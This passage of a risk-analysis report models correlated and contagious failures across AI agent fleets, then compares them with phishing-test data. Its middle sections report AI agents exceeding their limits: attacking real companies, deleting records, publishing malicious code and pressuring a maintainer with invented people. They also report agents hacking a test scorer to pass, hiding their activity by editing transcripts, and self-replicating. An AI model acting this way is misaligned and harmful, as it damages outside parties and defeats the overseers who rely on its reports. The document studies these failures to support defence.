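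Agreement on wrong answers also has to be compared with a baseline, because almost all models tend to give some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science problems, five times each. It then compares the agreement between each pair of models with the agreement expected from all the others.

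On 568 questions about future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers might have been in the training data were excluded. Human forecasters' errors are less correlated, typically at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap is approximate.

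All these results concern wrong answers to questions, so they apply only partly to a fleet of agents, whose containment also depends on their tools, permissions and instructions. In addition, models with the same weakness fail together only when they receive similar input. A popular web page, a widely used software package or a much-copied prompt can reach thousands of agents in a day. Two agents with identical weights may fail years apart if they never encounter similar material.

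### What deployments have in common

Model weights are the most widely shared component. All customers of a hosted model use the same weights, so a faulty update from the supplier can reach them all at once. Self-hosted servers also tend to run the same few families of open-weight models.

Serving software loads a model's weights and answers requests. Many operators who run their own models use the same few open-source packages for this, and a bug in one of them can expose a machine whichever model it runs. Operators with quite different models can also share a failure if they use the same sandbox product, cloud host or contractor. The misunderstanding behind the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, for example, involved a single outside firm. An insurer that covers many such operators may face all their claims at once.

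These overlaps are easy to miss because each operator sees only its own setup. Nagaraj and Lee propose that an organisation with many agents should keep a register of the model, prompts, tools and credentials each one uses. Two agents with the same permissions pose less combined risk if they run on different base models, but a list of individual risk ratings would not show this.

### When one failure causes others

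Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and the same idea works for deployments. Let R be the average number of further deployments that each failed deployment causes to fail. An initial failure leads on average to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

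The expected total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A small change in R has a larger effect when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it by only a sixth.

Spread does not change fleet risk, the chance of at least one failure, because some deployment has to fail before anything can spread. If the rates in the opening example cover only failures that start locally, fleet risk stays at 39% for any value of R. But the expected number of failures rises from 0.5 to 5 a year if R is 0.9.

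When R is above 1, each round of failures is at first larger on average than the one before. Growth stops once enough of the reachable deployments have failed that each new failure causes fewer than one other on average. This can happen while most of the fleet is still unaffected. Runaway growth is not certain, since the first few failures may cause no others. If each failed deployment has many small, independent chances to cause further failures, the probability s of runaway growth satisfies s = 1 − e^(−Rs). This gives 31% for R = 1.2 and 80% for R = 2.

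R depends on how many other deployments a compromised one can reach and how often the attack works on them. If a compromised agent can reach 20 others and the attack works on one in ten, it compromises two on average, so R is 2. Fixing slightly more than half of the vulnerable deployments would then bring R below 1. This means an outbreak can be stopped while some deployments remain vulnerable, although a criminal who needs only one victim can still exploit those. R is higher when deployments run similar models, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

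### A model of common shocks and contagion

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, use one mathematical framework to model failures that share a cause and failures that spread. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which is a standard tool in finance.

In the part about shared causes, each agent's harm has two components. One comes from the agent's own faults and averages μ. The other comes from a common shock, which occurs with probability p and adds an amount M to the harm done by the average agent. As the fleet grows, the agents' own faults average out and the expected shortfall per agent settles at

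μ + M × p / (1 − τ)

where 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst. In their example, μ is 0.15, M is 1, p is 3% and the worst cases are the worst 5%. Expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. But all the cases with a shock fall within the worst 5%, where they make up three-fifths of the total, so the average harm there is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. A larger fleet does not bring this figure down. Without the common shock, it would sink to 0.15.

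This floor is compatible with the finding that shared causes reduce fleet risk. The floor describes the average harm per agent in a bad case, while the finding is about the likelihood of a first failure. Because the floor is an amount per agent, total harm in a bad case grows in proportion to the size of the fleet.

The floor follows almost directly from the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that a shock reaches agents across the fleet, that it is no more likely than the worst cases in question (p ≤ 1 − τ), and that the agents' own faults are independent of it and of each other. Whether any flaw in a real model behaves this way would have to be tested. Their result for irreversible harm also follows closely from the assumptions. In their model, monitoring acts only after the harmful action, so it cannot lower the floor, and the only ways to lower it are to remove the dangerous permission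 or expose fewer agents to the shock.

In the contagion model, the agents form a random network in which each link passes on a compromise with a fixed probability. R is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability, and the threshold is again 1. When R is below 1, the expected number of compromised agents stays small however large the fleet is. When R is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share s of the fleet given by the same equation as before, s = 1 − e^(−Rs). At R = 2, that share is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into four isolated segments limits an outbreak from one starting point to 20% of the fleet, and 16 segments limit it to 5%. These limits don't apply if an attacker can start in every segment.

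A compromised agent can also cause harm through another agent by sending it a request that looks authorised, which the second agent carries out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. If the technical links alone give an R (the average number of agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise) of 0.8, the fleet appears safe, but if persuasion contributes another 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded by such a request can also pass on the technical compromise. If it can pass on only the request, R must exceed 1 on one of the two routes alone for an outbreak to take off.

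Using diverse models may not be a complete remedy either. In one version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the agents share no components but defer to each other more under stress, so their behaviour moves together in bad conditions and a floor appears again. The evidence on deference is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals in the original study. But models explicitly instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The result also assumes that models defer more under stress, which nobody has yet tested.

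The contagion results depend on the shape of the network. Real systems have hubs, such as a tool that hundreds of agents call, and hubs can raise R even if the average number of links stays the same. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative, because fleet-wide events are so rare that the records may contain one or none. Total failure counts also can't distinguish a shared cause from spread. Fifty failures in a week could result from either, but operators would need to repair the common component to fix a shared flaw and cut connections to stop contagion.

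### Evidence that models can spread

An AI system could spread by copying itself to new machines, or by using passwords and access keys from one system to enter another. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gave two open-weight models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate running copy of itself in half the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in nine out of ten. The models already had access to their own weights, so the trials tested their skill at setting up software more than their ability to get past security.

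*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, covers more of the steps, including obtaining money and computing power, copying out model weights and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9. Identity checks by cloud companies were among the main obstacles. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of current limits.

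In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude collected login details and tried them on other systems with little human help, though it sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. People chose the targets and directed the campaign, so it was misuse rather than a containment failure. By contrast, the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 had not been instructed to go there.

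## Containment failures recorded in AI testing

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test. Most containment failures whose frequency anyone can estimate come from tests, because testers know how many runs they started and usually keep a transcript of each one. A news report of an accident at an ordinary company describes the failure but not how many runs passed without incident.

### Anthropic's four incidents

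Anthropic's July 2026 review covered the 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six runs were affected, across three incidents. All three incidents arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The machines were online by mistake, and the prompts set no limits on where the model could look.

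Four of the six runs belonged to one incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records. In the second incident, Mythos 5, a more capable model, published the malicious software package mentioned earlier and got into a security company's live database. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping.

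Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The incident dated from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had picked out for possible signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

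Seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, is of little use as a failure rate because only about 2% of the transcripts showed even a possible sign of internet access. Most of the others probably gave the model no opportunity to fail. The July figures are a better basis for estimating the rate because they cover only runs in which access was at least possible.

The count of seven also includes only serious cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or reaching data behind a restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but the actions were still outside the limits it had meant to set. The rate of all failures is therefore higher than the rate of serious ones.

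### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks and identified 19 separate unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

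Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default.

Some of the prompts contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards out-of-bounds solutions. These mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

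### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger. Wijk and Cotra, working for METR, and Greenblatt, working for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

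About 1,200 agents began communicating and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on the company's servers and moving through its infrastructure. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

A failure rate per agent would be misleading here because the agents did not act independently. Of the 533 that were active on the message board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined in. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 700 would be 2.3% of them, and the usual formula, which assumes independence, would give a margin of error of only about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate of how often such attacks begin should count the whole attack as one event.

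Other developers have disclosed failures without saying how many tests they ran. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions that Meta mistakenly gave a model internet access during a test, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

### The rates and their uncertainty

When there are few failures, the true failure rate may be well above or below the observed rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated using a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The intervals below assume that runs fail independently and that runs in the same row have the same failure rate.

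| What is counted | Failures | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review, incidents | 3 in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Anthropic's July review, affected runs | 6 in 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| AISI, all models | 10 in 122 runs | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 in 43 runs | 21% | 10% to 36% |
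| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 in 35 runs | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |

The assumptions are generous. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so the three incidents are a fairer count of independent events than the six runs. Even three may be too many, because one partner, Irregular, built all the environments. If a single misunderstanding caused all three incidents, they count as one event in 141,006 runs, and the interval is about 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000.

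AISI's runs were linked as well. One agent left accounts and files for others, and later agents found and used them. If such links meant that the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval around 8% would widen to roughly 2% to 24%.

### Why the rates differ so much

AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Both organisations had the usual cyber filters switched off, which probably raised both rates but explains none of the gap between them.

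Internet access could explain all of it. For a failure that needs an open connection,

failure rate = chance that the run is online × chance that the model misuses the connection

Every run in AISI's test was online, so the first factor, the share of runs that were online, was 1. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained access, and many of them may never have been online. If models misused an open connection in 8% of online runs at both organisations, only about 73 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have been online, given that six were affected.

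Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI could also have reported its results as 19 actions in 122 runs, or 16 per 100. If the whole affair counts as one incident, the rate is 0.8 per 100 runs, so the choice of unit alone can change the figure by a factor of 19.

Behaviour also varies by model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

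But a model's failure rate can change enormously with the task. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. For Mythos 5.1, that is 100 times the rate in AISI's exercises. The two teams measured slightly different actions, but the gap is a reason not to treat a failure rate as a fixed property of a model.

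Some of the low rates may also reflect models recognising the test. In their written reasoning, the newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers and operators intend, although Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also doubtful, because its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might behave differently on a real network.

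### Failures that nobody noticed

All these rates cover only detected failures. If testers detect a share d of the failures that occur, then on average

true rate = observed rate ÷ d

The table applies this to Anthropic's three July incidents and to the opening example of 5,000 deployments, assuming the example's yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 includes only detected failures.

| Share of failures detected | Estimated true number of incidents | Incidents per run | Fleet risk in the opening example |
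|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 39% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 in 35,000 | 49% |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 63% |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 4,700 | 99.3% |

Anthropic's first search found three of the four serious incidents now known (75%), but with only four cases, the confidence interval for that share runs from 19% to 99%. The later scan found all four, which is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. Anthropic already knew about those four, and a failure that one search can find is probably easier than average for another to find.

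The affected organisations provided little warning. Anthropic could reach two of the three involved in its July incidents, and neither had noticed anything. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and its general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

Failures that a model hides are the most likely to be missing from the count. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. At OpenAI, agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its own incidents.

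Anthropic could look again because it had kept its transcripts. An operator that deletes its logs after three months could not have discovered a January failure in August.

### Operational error or misaligned model

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they were offline, the exercise called for an attack, and the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. At the end of August, Anthropic blamed both an operational security failure and two alignment problems. By September it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. Anthropic now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion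 let the task continue.

Support for the new explanation comes largely from experiments with Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context, it classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of them that way in its reasoning.

Anthropic also restarted the run from a point just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the extra evidence. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time if it came last, but only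 40% if it came three steps earlier.

The most encouraging observation from July was that the research model decided to stop its attack. But when Anthropic restarted the run, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

AISI reached similar conclusions about its own case. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. The model continued the simulated attack in every sample. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Operators would normally put a ban like this in the main instructions, where it might work better. But six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that attacking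 would harm real people.

Outside experts emphasise different parts of the problem. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warned that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, pointed out that similar conduct has appeared at several developers even though they have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure was the lack of monitoring.

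The evidence supports both explanations. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but its experiments show that the model's behaviour was also a problem. In the formula above, halving either the chance of an open connection or the chance that the model misuses it halves the failure rate. Across a fleet, however, a wrong network setting usually affects fewer deployments than a flaw in shared weights. The two factors are also not fully separate, since the agents in the OpenAI incident created a way out themselves.

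Independent review of the incidents is incomplete. In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Both reviews were still pending when AISI published its findings in October. Irregular was conducting its own investigation at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

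### From tests to ordinary deployments

If 5,000 ordinary deployments each made 100 runs a year, Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 would mean about 21 affected runs a year. This estimate assumes an ordinary run is as likely to be affected as a hacking exercise with the filters off.

In these tests, Anthropic asked an agent to break into a network and left it to work for 10 to 34 hours, which few customers do. Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in the tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also tested its commercial safeguards against the three July incidents. The cyber filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in its coding agent would have blocked two.

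If safeguards stop two-thirds of failures and only one ordinary run in 1,000 is as risky as the tests, the expected number of failures falls from 21 to 0.007 a year, and fleet risk is about 0.7%. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Three incidents are also too few to establish how well the safeguards work, because two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

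Other differences raise the estimate. Anthropic and AISI specialize in the dangers of AI, yet they ran tests with unintended internet access, faulty prompts or inadequate monitoring. Ordinary operators probably make such mistakes at least as often, and those who run open-weight models may have no filters. The milder cases that Anthropic disclosed in October came partly from its staff's everyday use of Claude, so unintended actions also happen outside evaluations.

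Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far their findings apply outside cybersecurity exercises. Their employer, UK AISI, gives other testers advice that holds however far the findings apply. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

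## What phishing tests show about small repeated risks

AI testing has produced too few serious incidents for anyone to observe the risk building up across many operators. Phishing tests come closer to showing how small repeated risks add up. A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In a test, an organisation sends its staff a harmless imitation and records who clicks. Clicks are common enough to count, the organisation knows exactly how many people received each email, and everyone faces a similar risk. Organisations also repeat the tests for months or years.

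### The UC San Diego Health trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly phishing test campaigns that UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, ran in 2023. The data cover 19,789 employees, each of whom received at most one test email a month.

The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, presented as plain text or as an interactive exercise. The hospital also varied which emails people received and in what order, so the researchers could separate the effect of the training from that of the email.

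The ten emails, or lures, differed enormously in how many people they fooled.

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Shared OneDrive document | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Document to sign (sent twice to some staff) | 23,526 | 9.6% |
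| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked a link in the test phishing email. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails.

### Comparing the trial with the formula

Weighted by the number of recipients, the average click rate in the table is about 12.7%, and employees received about 7.5 emails each. If everyone had the same chance of clicking and each email were independent of the others, the share of employees who clicked at least once would be

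1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 64%

and about 1% would click at least four times. In fact 56% clicked at least once and 3.5% at least four times. Fewer people clicked than the formula predicts, but those who did clicked more often.

Differences between lures can't explain this. Using each lure's own click rate raises the prediction from 64% to about 65% and slightly lowers the predicted share of people with four clicks, so both predictions are further from the observed results.

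Unequal numbers of emails explain a little of the difference. Some employees joined or left during the trial, so they received fewer emails and had fewer chances to click. Even in the most extreme case, where a few employees received one email and everyone else received eight, the prediction would fall only to about 62%. And even if everyone received eight emails and clicked at the average rate, only 1.2% of people would click four or more times.

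Most of the gap therefore probably comes from persistent differences between people. Suppose a fifth of employees click on 31% of emails and the rest click on 8%. The average is still close to 12.7%, but 56% of people click at least once and 3.6% click at least four times, almost exactly as in the trial. These two groups are hypothetical, and a smooth range from careful to careless people would also fit the results.

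In this example, the click-prone fifth of employees account for about half of all clicks. But 46% of the other employees also click at least once in 7.5 emails, so a hospital that prevented every click by the click-prone fifth would still have thousands of employees who clicked.

In the trial's first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. If every employee had that same chance of clicking each month, 56% would click at least once in eight months. This matches the trial's result, but only by coincidence. Later emails were more tempting on average than the first month's, which raised the share, and differences between employees lowered it by about the same amount.

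### The same pattern elsewhere

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company, who each received eight test emails over 15 months. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,300 employees of 20 companies belonging to one European holding company, who received roughly ten test emails each during 2024. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions for identical employees.

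| Workplace | Average click rate | Clicked at least once: predicted | Clicked at least once: actual | Clicked at least twice: predicted | Clicked at least twice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego Health | 12.7% | 64% | 56% | 24% | 26% |
| Logistics and finance company | 5.7% | 37% | 32% | 7% | 10% |
| European holding company | 5.1% | 41% | 35.5% | 9% | 12.5% |

All three workplaces had fewer clickers than predicted and more repeat clickers. Warnings explain part of the variation at the logistics company, where two-thirds of the employees saw one on the test emails and clicked much less. Allowing for the warnings changes the predictions to 35% and 8%, which still differ from the actual results.

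Another possible explanation for repeat clicking is that one click makes the next more likely. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. The average click rate was 12.5%. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not.

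Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. That follows from the lower estimate, but at the upper one, which is their main estimate, the earlier click accounts for about 65% of the gap in later clicking between people who clicked and people who didn't. The effect was larger when the next email used similar tricks, at 11.1 points for an identical set and 4.1 points for a completely different one.

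### Why other click rates are much lower

The hospital's average click rate is about nine times the median in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely used annual review of security incidents. The median was 1.4% for simulated emails and 2% for simulated phone calls and text messages, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

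PhishingBox, which sells such tests, points out that the 1.4% is the median across email campaigns, so a few very successful lures hardly affect it. But this explains only a small part of the difference, since the median for the hospital's ten lures is still 9.4%.

The choice of lure could matter much more. The hospital's two weakest emails had click rates of less than 2%, and an organisation that sent only emails like those would look about as safe as one with Verizon's typical click rate. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the effect of lure difficulty at an American financial technology firm. They rated each lure on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, which counts an email as hard if it contains few signs of fraud and fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails and 15.0% of hard ones. Rozema and Davis warn that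 organisations aiming for a click rate of around 2% may get there by sending easy emails.

Ho and colleagues also removed inactive accounts from their data, which raises the click rate because nobody reads email sent to those accounts. It is unclear how much each factor contributes.

Even the lower rate adds up quickly. If each recipient has an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is about 51% among 50 recipients and 99.9% among 500. The 51% figure would be somewhat lower if the difficulty of the lure were unknown, because that uncertainty affects all the recipients together.

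### Whether training helps

At UC San Diego Health, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest lures. Training also did little against the most tempting email, which was about the vacation policy. In the control group, 31.0% clicked on it, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups.

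Few employees paid much attention to the training. They completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received one and didn't finish it. The people who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the plain-text version did no better than those who didn't finish it. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so finishing one may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

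The hospital also required an annual security course, and employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Lain and colleagues got a worse result. Employees sent to a voluntary training page after clicking made 3,593 clicks in total, 16% more than the 3,087 in an equally large group without training. A false sense of security may explain the difference, since 43% of survey respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

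A smaller follow-up by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a slight benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the teaching.

The most favourable results come from studies without an untrained comparison group. At the European holding company, employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of test emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter. But the emails changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so easier emails could explain some or all of the fall.

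Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and they credit the training. The figure was 69% at the logistics company, where half of the employees received no training and the trained half did worse. At these click rates, most people who click once will not click again in the next few emails, with or without training.

Tel Aviv University describes another favourable result, from an Israeli institution with about 5,000 employees, but Ho and colleagues object that this study also lacked a true control group.

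Rozema and Davis did have a control group, and found that 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. They conclude that training does not work. But only 462 of their 12,511 participants were untrained, so the difference has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. Their result is compatible with a benefit as large as the hospital's 1.7 points.

Another trial is more hopeful but far too small to be conclusive. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), staff at a Norwegian hospital answered a survey shortly before a phishing test. A random half of the surveys included a message meant to make people notice conflicts between their security beliefs and their behavior. Of the staff who saw the message, 14 out of 32 clicked, compared with 22 out of 34 of those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant.

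Some training pages may work better than others. Hydari and colleagues found that the tendency to click again almost disappeared after pages that combined an appeal to emotion with encouragement to report suspicious emails. But each page was used in only one campaign, so something else about those campaigns may explain the result. Dawkins and Haney (2026) call the value of these programmes "hotly-debated" in *Beyond the Click*. The large randomised trials suggest that ordinary training changes click rates by a couple of percentage points at most, and sometimes raises them.

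Warnings reduced clicks much more. At the logistics company, employees who saw a short warning above the test emails clicked 64% less often than those who saw none, and a longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. But the company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on legitimate emails, and people might start to ignore them.

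### What carries over to AI operators

Risk should accumulate across AI operators much as it does across employees. When some operators are persistently more prone to failure than others, the same ones fail repeatedly, so a smaller share ever fail than if every operator had the average failure rate. However, the chance that at least one operator fails is slightly higher than it would be with equal rates. A survey showing that most operators have never had a failure would therefore be weak evidence about the chance of a failure somewhere.

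The difficulty of the attack should matter at least as much. The hospital's click rate varied 17-fold between lures, and the AI models in the previous section varied even more between tasks. An operator that tests its deployment only on easy cases will measure a low failure rate, and so will a supplier or regulator that lets operators choose their own tests.

The results on training suggest that written guidance for operators will do little on its own, especially if they can click past it. A safeguard that acts at the moment of decision, as the email warnings did, is more promising. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations prioritise spending on technical measures, such as security keys and password managers, over training.

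Having many targets can also help defenders. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. At the financial technology firm, 17 lures drew both reports and clicks, and for 9 of them the first report came before the first click. Operators could similarly warn each other about an attack moving through the fleet, but this would not help if the first failure does most of the damage.

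The rates in phishing tests cannot be used to estimate how often containment fails, because a click is not a breach. Employees at the logistics company clicked 6,680 times but took a dangerous further step, such as entering a password, 4,885 times. In the university campaigns that measured it, 3.0% of emails led someone to submit login details. Other defences may still stop an attacker who has a password, whereas in a containment failure the AI has, by definition, already got past the operator's limits.

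Unlike a person, an organisation can require two people to approve a change, or configure its software so that no employee can skip a safeguard, but it also has more staff and systems that can go wrong. Employees of one hospital share an email system and a set of rules, so they are probably more alike than thousands of unrelated operators. Failure rates may therefore vary more among operators than click rates do among employees.

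A safeguard's effect would also be much harder to measure if failures were rare. The hospital sent about 148,000 emails and recorded nearly 19,000 clicks, which was enough to detect an effect of 1.7 percentage points. If each email had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a click, like the yearly failure rate in the opening example, the trial would have produced about 15 clicks. A safeguard that halved the rate would have prevented seven or eight of them, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

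## Insiders and operators who remove safeguards on purpose

Some containment failures begin with a person who deliberately bypasses a safeguard, such as an employee who sells access to a deployment or an administrator who switches off an approval step to meet a deadline. These people already have legitimate access, so barriers against outsiders do little to stop them.

Insiders can also adapt to safeguards. Suppose an operator reviews 90% of the changes that staff make to an agent's permissions. If mistakes are spread evenly across all changes, the review can catch at most 90% of them. But an employee who knows which changes go unreviewed can hide a harmful one among them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether anyone was investigating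 him.

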